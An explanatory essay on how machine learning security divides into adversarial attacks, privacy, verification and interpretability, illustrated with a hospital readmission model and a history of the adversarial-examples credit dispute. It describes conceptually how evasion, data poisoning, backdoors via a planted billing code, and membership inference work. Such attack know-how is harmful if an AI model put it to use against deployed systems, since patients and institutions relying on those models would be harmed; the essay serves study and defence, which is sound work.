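# The division of machine learning security into separate subfields, and what it costs

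## What do the four subfields study?

Machine learning security, in its broad sense, is research on protecting machine learning models and their data, and on establishing that models behave as intended. Most of the work falls into four subfields. Adversarial machine learning deals with attackers who manipulate a model's inputs or training data. Privacy-preserving machine learning limits what a model reveals about the people whose records it was trained on. Verification provides mathematical proofs about models, and interpretability explains them. Many studies add a fifth concern, fairness, which is whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. As early as 2016, *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues) described research on the security and privacy of machine learning as "fragmented across several research communities".

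### A model that predicts readmission

A hospital might want to know which patients are likely to return within thirty days of discharge. It could train a model on the records of 10,000 past patients, which include their ages, diagnoses, laboratory results and whether they came back. The *model* is a function that takes a new patient's record and returns a risk score. The function contains adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and *training* is the search for parameter values that make the scores fit the past cases.

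To guide the search, engineers choose a *loss*, a number that grows as the score for a record departs from what happened to the patient. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if its parameter increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent trains the model by computing the gradient on a handful of records, moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeating this thousands of times. The parameters then stay fixed while the hospital runs the model on patients who were not in the training data and offers a follow-up visit to anyone who scores 0.8 or more. The same calculus also gives slopes with respect to the input, which measure how small changes to a patient's record would affect the score or the loss.

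Engineers usually judge such a model by its average accuracy on held-out records from the same source. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model with an excellent average can still be badly wrong on rare inputs, which an attacker is free to look for.

### Adversarial machine learning

Whether somebody could make the readmission model fail on purpose depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows the parameters and everything else about the system, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit records and read the scores.

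An *evasion* attack targets the model after training. Suppose a private clinic earns a fee for every follow-up visit. Its staff could change a few laboratory values, each by too little for an auditor to question, until the score crosses 0.8. The altered record is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. A *poisoning* attack happens during training. A clinic that contributes records to the training set could mislabel some of them to make the model less accurate for everyone or to shift its scores for a chosen group. It could also plant a *backdoor* by contributing records in which a rare billing code always accompanies readmission. The model then learns to flag any patient whose record carries the code, and behaves normally on everyone else.

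Attacks of this kind occur outside the laboratory, often in cruder form than the research literature suggests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

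The standard defence against evasion is *adversarial training*, or training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is a patient's record, y is the true outcome, θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes δ the attacker can make, for instance any shift of each laboratory value by up to a tenth of its range. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change that raises the loss most. The trainer then picks the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over patients.

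Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within S, moves the record a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has left S, and repeats. The trainer updates the parameters on these altered records, paired with their correct outcomes. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

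This is good evidence, but not proof. An exact inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change does worse damage, whereas a search can miss a harmful change that exists. A defence in this subfield therefore counts as successful when the model stays accurate against the strongest attacks anyone can devise, including *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. *Certified* robustness is a stronger result, a proved bound on how much any change of a given size can affect the output. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also takes a lot of computation, because each round of training includes an attack. It does not remedy poisoning, for which defenders try to clean the training data or use training methods that give suspicious records less weight.

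### Privacy-preserving machine learning

The hospital also worries that someone who can query the model could find out whose records are in the training set, even if the model's scores are all correct. Determining whether a given record was in the training set is called *membership inference*. If the hospital had trained the model only on patients with heart failure, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training set would also learn the neighbour's diagnosis.

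The attack works because models often behave differently on the records they trained on, typically making more confident predictions. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The attacker trains several "shadow" models to imitate the target, using data the attacker controls, and so knows which records each shadow model trained on. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish those records from the rest using only the shadow models' confidence scores, and applies it to the target's scores.

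One of their targets was similar to the readmission model. Google's prediction service had trained it on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records the attack labelled as members really were members, and for over twenty procedures the share was above 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Differential privacy* is the subfield's central definition, and it limits all attacks of this kind at once. Take a randomised training procedure M, and two datasets d and d′ that differ by one patient's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

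$$\Pr[M(d) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in O] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This δ is a probability and is unrelated to the attacker's change δ above. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of records, which is 1 in 10,000 for this hospital.

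Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain patient is in the data, and then studies the trained model. Leaving δ aside, the attacker's confidence can rise to at most 11% if ε is 0.1, 23% if ε is 1, and 99% if ε is 7. The privacy researcher who blogs as Ted writes in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that values above 5 "don't look great" on this reading. Large values are still common. The 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues, who add that the theoretical analysis often gives only a loose worst-case bound and that actual privacy is hard to estimate. They recommend auditing, which means planting artificial records in the training set and measuring how visible they are in the finished model.

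Differential privacy protects a person only from the consequences of having contributed a record. People often expect it to also prevent inferences drawn from general patterns, but it doesn't. If a model learns that kidney disease raises the risk of readmission, anyone can draw conclusions about a kidney patient who was never in the data. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model could prevent this, since the correlation holds for the whole population.

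DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network under this definition, modifies stochastic gradient descent by clipping gradients and adding noise. At each step, it draws a random sample of records and computes a separate gradient for each. It shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, which limits how much any one patient's record can affect the update. It then adds up the gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ times C, enough to obscure any one patient's contribution. Finally, it divides the result by the sample size and takes the usual descent step.

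Each training step leaks a little information, and an accounting method adds up the leakage. Abadi and colleagues give an example that fits the hospital well. With 1% of the records in each sample, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, their method gives an ε of about 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run because its bound on the leakage was looser.

Success in this subfield means proving a small ε while keeping the model useful, and these goals conflict. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that DP-SGD often degrades performance considerably and can amplify existing biases. Standards are also limited, and in March 2025 NIST published guidelines to help organisations evaluate vendors' privacy claims.

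### Verification

*Formal verification* means proving that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The property need not involve an attacker. For example, the hospital might want to know that measurement error alone can never push a certain patient over the threshold, or that a worse kidney value never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. The approach comes from methods for checking conventional software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) uses avionics as its standard of comparison, since engineers in that industry use such proofs to certify aircraft code.

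A toy version of the readmission model shows the method. Let it take two laboratory values, both on a scale from 0 to 1: creatinine c, which rises when the kidneys fail, and haemoglobin h. It has two *neurons*, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and, in the most common design, replace any negative result with zero:

- A = max(0, 2c − h)
- B = max(0, c − h − 0.1)
- score = A − B

A patient with c = 0.5 and h = 0.3 gets A = 0.7, B = 0.1 and a score of 0.6, which is under 0.8. If each measurement may be off by up to 0.1, c lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and h between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges contain infinitely many possible patients, so testing cannot cover them all.

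Interval arithmetic covers them by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The sum inside A lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The sum inside B lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so B itself lies between 0 and 0.3. The score therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. This proves that no measurement error of this size takes the score above 1.0, but it doesn't show whether the score can reach 0.8.

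In fact it cannot. The interval bound is loose because it pairs the highest A with the lowest B, and no single patient has both. A more careful method treats two cases separately. Where B is above zero, the score simplifies to c + 0.1, which is at most 0.7. Where B is zero, c exceeds h by at most 0.1, and the score 2c − h is at most 0.6, which completes the hospital's proof.

Interval arithmetic is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it isn't *complete*, because it can fail to prove something true. Splitting into cases restores completeness, but every neuron that might or might not be at zero can double the number of cases. Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that complete methods generally took several hours on networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and Vassilev and colleagues still listed poor scalability among the limits of formal verification in 2025. Many proofs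 also treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, although computers round. Success is a sound proof of a property worth having, for a network of the size people really use. Somebody has to write that property down first, and nobody knows how to do that for "the score is right".

*Verifiable computation* has a similar name to formal verification, but it proves that a computation was run as claimed. Suppose the hospital sends its records to an outside company and gets scores back. The company might have secretly replaced the approved model with a cheaper one. To show that it didn't, the company can attach to each score a cryptographic proof that the score came from running the approved parameters on that record. The hospital can check the proof without having to trust the company. Similar proofs can cover a training run. Such a proof doesn't show whether the model is any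 good, so a company can correctly prove that it ran a model with a backdoor in it. Formal verification has the opposite gap, since a theorem about the approved model is of little use to a hospital receiving scores from a different one.

### Interpretability

When the model flags a patient, the doctor will want to know why. Interpretability researchers try to answer that question and a more ambitious one, how the network arrives at its scores in general. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of explanation for a single prediction.

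*Attribution* assigns each input a number for its influence on the score. A simple version uses the slopes. For the toy patient with c = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the slope is 1 for creatinine and 0 for haemoglobin, so this version attributes the score to creatinine alone. A *counterfactual* explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome, usually the one the person wanted. For example, this patient would have got the follow-up visit if creatinine had been 0.7 instead of 0.5. *Example-based* explanations identify the past patients whose records most influenced the score.

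*Mechanistic interpretability* aims to describe how the network computes, which none of these does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The toy model is small enough to translate fully. As long as 2c is larger than h, its two neurons together return the smaller of 2c − h and c + 0.1. Haemoglobin therefore does affect the output, but only for patients whose level is above c − 0.1. The attribution for one patient was accurate but did not show this.

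Real networks are harder to analyze this way. Researchers look for *features*, which are properties the network represents internally, and *circuits*, which are small groups of connected features that carry out a task. In an image network, a feature might be a detector for curves. Ideally each neuron would represent one feature, but many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of neuron activity. A neuron in a full-sized readmission model might respond both to kidney disease and to discharge on a Friday, so its activity alone would not show which was present.

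The criteria for success are less settled here than in the other subfields. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that even the basic terms lack universally accepted definitions, and that most current work addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. The better tests of an explanation are interventions. If the account of the toy model is right, switching off neuron B should raise the patient's score from 0.6 to 0.7, and it does. An explanation that correctly predicts the results of many such experiments deserves some trust, though it may still be wrong about experiments nobody has run.

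The four subfields differ in their opponents as much as in their methods:

| Subfield | Question about the hospital model | Guards against | Kind of guarantee | Home discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Can someone make it fail on purpose? | Attackers who alter inputs or training data | Mostly experimental; sometimes a proved bound | Computer security and machine learning |
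| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Does it reveal who was in the training data? | Anyone who can query or inspect the model | A proved probabilistic limit, set by ε and δ | Cryptography, theory of computation and statistics |
| Verification | Does a stated property hold for every input in a set? | Any violation, malicious or accidental | A proof about one trained model | Formal methods for software |
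| Interpretability | Why this score, and how does the network compute it? | Errors and biases that nobody has noticed | None; explanations backed by experiments | Machine learning, with ideas from neuroscience |

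## How did the work come to be divided, and how deep is the division?

The four subfields started in different parts of computer science, in response to different problems, and for years their researchers had little reason to meet.

### Where each subfield began

Adversarial machine learning began with spam. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field's first paper to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past a linear filter. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek took up the problem soon afterwards. A linear filter gives every word a weight and blocks a message if the weights total more than a set limit. Suppose "pills" has a weight of 3, "cheap" has 1, "meeting" has −2, and the limit is 0. The message "cheap pills" scores 4, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "pills" and adds "meeting", the score falls to −1, and people can still read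 the advertisement. Spammers can change fewer words by starting with those that have the largest weights. Before 2010, defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, which forced spammers to change more words.

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues looked beyond spam and sorted attacks on learning systems into those made during training and those made afterward. Security researchers discussed such attacks at a workshop they held at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2007, and at their annual Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), which reached its tenth edition in 2017.

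Privacy research has roots in both databases and cryptography. In 2000, two papers titled "Privacy Preserving Data Mining" appeared. Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant presented theirs at a database conference and proposed adding random noise to each person's record. Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas presented theirs at a cryptography conference, with a method that let two organisations compute a joint result without showing each other their records.

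Differential privacy followed in 2006, when Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith showed at the Theory of Cryptography Conference that the noise added to a published statistic should be proportional to the most that any one record can change the result. One record can change a count of heart-failure patients by at most 1, however many patients the hospital has, so a little noise is enough. DP-SGD, which made the idea practical for deep networks, came ten years later.

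Formal-methods researchers turned to neural networks in 2010. At the Computer Aided Verification conference, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented a method that replaces a network with an approximation that allows every output the real network could give and some that it couldn't. If the approximation satisfies a safety property, so does the network. If it doesn't, the method tests the apparent violation on the real network and refines the approximation if the violation is a false alarm.

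This worked only for very small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex at the same conference. To limit the number of cases, Reluplex splits a neuron into its zero and non-zero cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks with 300 neurons from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones.

Interpretability has the least definite beginning. Around 2013, computer vision researchers began producing images showing what made a network's neurons respond. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single input. They also tested whether its explanations helped people choose the better of two models, the kind of evidence that specialists in human-computer interaction ask for. Language researchers took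 up the subject in large numbers slightly later. According to *From Insights to Actions* (2024), two leading conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP, have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020.

### Venues and standards of proof

By the late 2010s, someone with a new result about the reliability of neural networks could send it to a security workshop or to a cryptography, formal-methods or vision conference, and reviewers at each expected different things. Cryptographers wanted a definition and a theorem covering every possible attacker. Formal-methods reviewers wanted a sound proof about a particular system. Security reviewers would accept experiments if someone had seriously tried to break the defence.

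In machine learning, the usual evidence was accuracy on held-out data. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that this test assumes training and test examples come independently from the same source. An attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The clinic that earns a fee for follow-up visits would submit records unlike those of real patients, and once it found one that worked, could submit that record repeatedly. A researcher who accepts the assumption has no reason to worry about either tactic.

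Reviewers trained in one standard plausibly undervalue work done to another, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The nearest evidence concerns FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the conference 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, and 3.11 for how the mix of disciplines had affected the quality of peer review. A common suggestion was to separate the tracks and reviewing pools by expertise, which would restore some of the division the conference was meant to overcome. Only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, and few of them were probably specialists in verification or adversarial attacks.

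The venues have since come to overlap more in what they publish. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) counts 22 works on differential privacy at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2020 and 21 in 2021. Three of the survey papers listed in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) appeared at a security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in 2023 and 2024. They cover certified robustness, privacy attacks that infer information about the training data, and explanations in the presence of attackers.

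Research on machine learning defences may be more separate from formal methods than from computer security. *Landseer* (2026) lists the venues of 54 works on such defences. Three machine learning conferences account for 28 of them and the four main security conferences for seven, while no formal-methods conference appears. The works were selected for one project, so the absence is only suggestive.

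Venues are an imperfect guide to the division, because papers on a single topic can be just as scattered across them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that, like the hospital's, use tables of data, found 53 papers in 46 venues.

### The dispute over adversarial examples

The best-documented case of researchers missing earlier work occurred within adversarial machine learning, when deep learning researchers who joined the field later overlooked work by security specialists. Interest grew quickly after a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which appeared at a conference in 2014, reported that changes too small to see could make a deep network misclassify an image. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions from the previous two years. Many of these papers treated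 2014 as the start of the subject. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and argue that the newcomers rediscovered much that specialists in spam and malware already knew.

By 2010 those specialists knew that a few well-chosen changes defeat a linear classifier. Many of them hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They suggested that the detector was robust because its nonlinear transformation was hard to invert.

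Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and their colleagues suspected that the attack was poorly suited to that target. They replaced it with a method in which the attacker computes how a small change in each feature of the file would affect the detector's score, then changes the features in the direction that makes the file look most legitimate, within a fixed budget of changes. In their 2013 paper, the method defeated nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and also worked on images of handwritten digits. An attacker who couldn't see inside the target could train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and have a good chance of fooling the target with the resulting file. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack on PDF detectors and found that the nonlinear ones were vulnerable after all.

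Biggio and Roli say that deep learning researchers later independently rediscovered several of these methods, including projected gradient descent and the attack through a substitute model, which broke a well-known defence called distillation.

Biggio and Roli also think the newcomers took a step backwards when they defined an adversarial example by the smallest change that causes an error. The size of that change measures how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker does not need to keep the change so small, and will make the largest change they can to make the model confidently wrong. Security researchers therefore plotted accuracy against the largest change the attacker could make. Such a plot can show that the model that is most accurate without an attack becomes less accurate than another as this limit increases, which a single minimum distance would not show.

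Biggio and Roli were defending their own early work, so it helps that others agree with them. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, write that papers on deep networks "seem unaware of the earlier research", and that the importance of threat models was lost as a result. But this is the reviewers' impression and they did not count papers to support it. They also cite Biggio and Roli as support.

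Goodfellow, who co-wrote the Szegedy paper and coined the term "adversarial examples" for it, describes the two discoveries of gradient-based attacks as concurrent. Biggio's group published first, in 2013, and Szegedy's paper appeared online late that year. But Goodfellow's earliest written record of Szegedy's result is a 2012 email from the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. If these dates are right, Szegedy's group could not have learned of the attack from Biggio's published paper.

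The groups also started from different questions, as Biggio and Roli acknowledge. Their own group wanted to evade malware detectors. The paper from Szegedy's group, which made adversarial examples famous, began as interpretability research. The group wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify one kind of object as another. The researchers expected the background or the shape of the object to change, and were surprised to see almost no difference.

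Goodfellow explains that earlier results attracted so little attention because, before about 2013, machine learning models made so many ordinary mistakes that nobody found one caused deliberately interesting. A mistake became puzzling only when the same model matched human accuracy on a benchmark. Serban and colleagues identify two other differences. The early literature had no notion of a minimal change, and it mostly concerned security tools, such as spam filters and virus detectors. After Szegedy's paper, researchers asked whether any application of machine learning was safe from attack.

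The charge of rediscovery is therefore weak for the original finding but much stronger for what followed. When deep learning researchers proposed distillation as a defence, the idea behind the attack that broke it had been in print for about two years. Credit is also still disputed. Biggio and Roli say that their 2013 paper contained the first experiment in which adversarial examples transferred from one model to another, while Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation. The two sides now agree more on the substance. Goodfellow's preferred definition no longer requires the change to be small, and Goodfellow describes the standard game of making tiny changes to images as a tool for basic research with little relevance to practical security.

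### Measurements of the four-way division

One well-documented case cannot show how deep the division is in general. For that, researchers have turned to counting words, citations and co-authors.

The closest thing to a map of all four subfields is *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses CSET's Map of Science, which groups research papers into more than 120,000 clusters based on citations. Toney and Probasco searched for AI papers from 2010 to 2021 that had a word such as "privacy", "robustness" or "interpretability" in the title or abstract, and kept the 18 clusters in which such papers made up at least a quarter of the total. Adversarial attacks, explainable AI, differential privacy, and the verification and testing of neural networks were in separate clusters. The division continued below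 that level, with backdoors in a different cluster from small changes to inputs.

These results reflect the four-way division but give little idea of its depth. A procedure that cuts science into 120,000 clusters will separate many topics whose researchers regularly read each other's work. The depth depends on how often papers in one cluster cite papers in another, compared with what chance would produce. Toney and Probasco plot citations between clusters using their keywords, but keywords are a poor substitute for subfields. "Robustness" alone occurs in 8,758 clusters across AI research. An earlier CSET report warned that counts based on such words can mislead, because some papers containing them are about something else. For example, research that used AI to check whether cyclists wore helmets counted as "safety".

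Toney and Probasco also list the ten papers that the 18 clusters cite most. Five of the papers belong to the main cluster on adversarial attacks, three to explainable AI, and two to federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays with its owners. None comes from differential privacy or verification. Size must explain some of this, because a large subfield's own citations can be enough to put its papers on the list.

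A study of vocabulary supports the same conclusion for privacy. For *An Interpretable Graph-based Mapping of Trustworthy Machine Learning Research*, Derzsy, Majumdar and Malik (2021) collected 7,328 papers, 221 from FAccT and the rest from a large series of machine learning proceedings. They linked words that occurred in the same abstract, giving more weight to pairs that did so more often. They then used an algorithm to look for communities, which are groups of words with more links among themselves than to the rest.

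Seven of 41 word stems related to trustworthy machine learning, including those of "differential", "privacy" and "preserve", were in one community of 405 words. Another 26, including those of "interpret" and "transparent", were in a community of 1,127 words that was mostly about fairness. Derzsy and colleagues suggest that privacy is separate because differential privacy is older and has a more developed theory.

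The study's word list came largely from fairness research and contains no terms specific to adversarial attacks or verification. The study can therefore show a gap between privacy and a mixture of fairness and interpretability, but it leaves out half of the four-way division. Vocabulary is also an indirect measure, since two groups can read each other's papers closely and still use different words. Only 484 of the 7,328 papers counted as trustworthy machine learning papers.

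Laufer and colleagues took the FAccT conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, added the papers that cite them or that they cite, and ran the same kind of community search on the resulting network. Explainability was one of the ten largest communities, and privacy and security together formed another. This supports a gap between interpretability and the other subfields, but it groups privacy with security. The network contains only papers with a direct citation link to FAccT, so it shows the subfields from the perspective of a fairness conference and would exclude most work on verification or DP-SGD. *Responsible AI* (2024), a broader study of publications, similarly found that its core articles clustered around privacy and security, with only a few on explainability.

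### Measurements of similar divisions

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger and more recent studies, measures citation links within and between language processing, computer vision and general machine learning, which it represents with papers from NeurIPS. It covers 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 and divides the number of links within or between fields by the number expected if citations were random. A result of 1 means no preference. If the three fields were the same size, a result of 3 for links within a field would mean that its papers never cited work outside it.

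For 2022 to 2024, papers in each field linked to others in the same field between 2.1 and 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers derived many of these links from similarities between texts rather than from citations. When they repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations, the range was lower, from 1.99 to 2.26. Language papers cited vision papers at only 0.06 times the chance rate, but vision papers cited machine learning papers slightly more often than chance, at 1.12 times the rate.

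The study gives an idea of how much neighbouring fields of AI normally cite themselves, so it would not be unusual if the four subfields cited themselves about twice as often as expected by chance. It does not measure the four-way division itself, because all three fields it covers include adversarial, privacy and interpretability papers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the gap between AI safety, which aims to keep capable systems under control, and AI ethics, which deals with bias and other social harms. They filtered the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025, first with keywords and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp. If two camps of similar size mixed freely, the figure would be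 about half.

Their claim that the connection between the camps is fragile has weaker support. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, whatever the topic. The camps were also only somewhat further apart than chance would predict, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so on this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from the safety camp. About half of the authors in the network had a mixed record of safety and ethics work.

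The division between safety and ethics does not match the division among the four subfields. Roytburg and Miller's keywords for safety include interpretability, formal verification, adversarial testing and robustness, and those for ethics include data privacy. Three of the four subfields therefore fall mostly in the safety camp, and the study cannot detect any distance among them. At most, it could give some evidence of the distance between privacy and the other three, but the ethics camp also contains work on discrimination, labour and misinformation, which would obscure that distance.

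The next year, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for problems that the two camps share. They sorted 3,555 papers by topic and found that both camps work on interpretability, adversarial robustness and privacy, including differential privacy. They then had a language model rate how far each paper engages with the other camp and combines the concerns of both. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and only 59 papers truly bridged the camps. None of those 59 dealt with robustness against attackers, whereas about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. At that rate, around 12 of the 59 would have.

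The 95.4% figure makes the division look deeper than it is, because a paper that never mentions the other camp counts as disengaged even if it had no reason to mention it. A proof about the convergence of a training method, for example, might have no such reason. The ratings were also hard to make. The researchers' judgements at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement rose to a respectable level after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

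The robustness finding is more relevant to the four subfields, because it suggests that two groups can work on the same technical problem without connecting their work. But it comes from a small number of papers and concerns the gap between safety and ethics.

### The study that would settle the question

No published study appears to have counted citations among all four subfields and compared the counts with what chance would produce. Most of the method already exists in *From Insights to Actions*, which traces the influence of interpretability on language processing. It starts with every paper at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023 and adds the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier assigns the added papers to research topics based on their titles and abstracts. The data also distinguish citations that only provide background from those that use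 another paper's method or compare results with it.

A study of machine learning security would have to draw on papers from machine learning, security, cryptography and formal-methods conferences, since using only one of these would overstate the importance of its subfield. Researchers would label a sample of papers by hand, allowing a paper to belong to more than one subfield, and train a classifier on them. For each pair of subfields, they would compare the number of citations with the number expected from the subfields' sizes. If privacy papers made up 20% of the literature but received 2% of the citations in adversarial papers, the ratio would be 0.1, which is close to the ratio for language and vision. Researchers should also account for dates and venues, or they might mistake the habits of a conference for those of a subfield.

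A low ratio would still not prove that researchers had missed relevant work, because adversarial researchers may have no use for most privacy papers. To find out, the study could look for pairs of papers that address the same problem and check whether the later paper is less likely to cite the earlier one when the two come from different subfields. The substitute-model attack of 2013 and its successors in deep learning would make a good trial case, since the answer is already known. Software that compares texts could suggest many of the pairs, but it would tend to miss those that use different words for the same thing, so specialists would have to find these by hand.

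## Which problems have been studied twice under different names?

Specialists have already found, by hand, several problems that were studied under two names. Effort was duplicated only if people redid work they could have read. This is not always what happened, because researchers sometimes knowingly borrow a method and rename it for a new purpose.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

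Suppose a bank scores loan applications with the formula 3a + 4b − 10, where a is the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros and b is their savings in tens of thousands. It lends to anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with a monthly income of €1,000 and savings of €10,000 scores 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the bank refuses.

The applicant asks what the smallest change is that would have secured the loan. The score rises fastest in the direction of its slopes, (3, 4). That arrow has length 5, so each unit of distance in its direction adds 5 points. The applicant needs 3 points, which takes a distance of 3/5 = 0.6, and the nearest point on the boundary is

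$$(1,\,1) + 0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{5},\,\tfrac{4}{5}\right) = (1.36,\ 1.48)$$

In euros, that is an income of 1,360 and savings of 14,800. The bank could send the applicant these figures as advice, or an applicant who doesn't have the money could type them into the form. The calculation is the same either way. It is one step of DeepFool, a 2016 attack that repeats the step on more complicated models until the classification changes.

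Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, recognised the overlap with adversarial examples. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they describe the altered image produced by DeepFool, an adversarial attack, as "a counterfactual by a different name" and recommend using the attackers' optimisation techniques. Their own method looks for an input that is close to the original and has a score close to the desired one. They objected to how attackers measured distance, because most attacks favoured tiny changes to many variables, and a person can act more easily on advice about one or two.

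Even for this small model, the smallest change that gets the loan depends on how distance is measured. If distance means the total change across both features, the smallest change is to leave income alone and save another €7,500. If it means the largest change to any one feature, a common choice for attacks on images, the smallest change is to raise both a and b by about 0.43. Wachter and colleagues prefer the total, after dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies between people. If savings typically varied by 0.5 and income by 1, the extra savings would be a distance of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, while raising income alone by €1,000 would be a distance of only 1, so the bank would advise the applicant to earn more.

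Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the main difference between the two ideas is the true label, since only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. If a model that reads handwritten digits were always right, one could still ask for the smallest change that would make it read a 3 as a 9. The resulting image would really be a 9, so the model would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben also argues that distance cannot define the two ideas, because it depends on what the user wants. For example, an attacker may also want a realistic input, since it is less likely to arouse suspicion.

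The other difference Freiesleben describes is that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different result, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purpose. Suppose an explanation changed both an applicant's income and their gender when changing income alone would have reversed the refusal. Gender would look like a cause of the refusal even if it had no effect on the score. An attacker could make the same unnecessary change without weakening the attack.

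Browne and Swift (2020) disagree. In *Semantics and explanation*, they hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. They argue that people can understand a change in income, but that a list of pixel changes explains nothing to them. Freiesleben replies that researchers have produced understandable counterfactuals for images and that others have designed attacks for financial data. In Freiesleben's own loan example, an attacker gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than they do.

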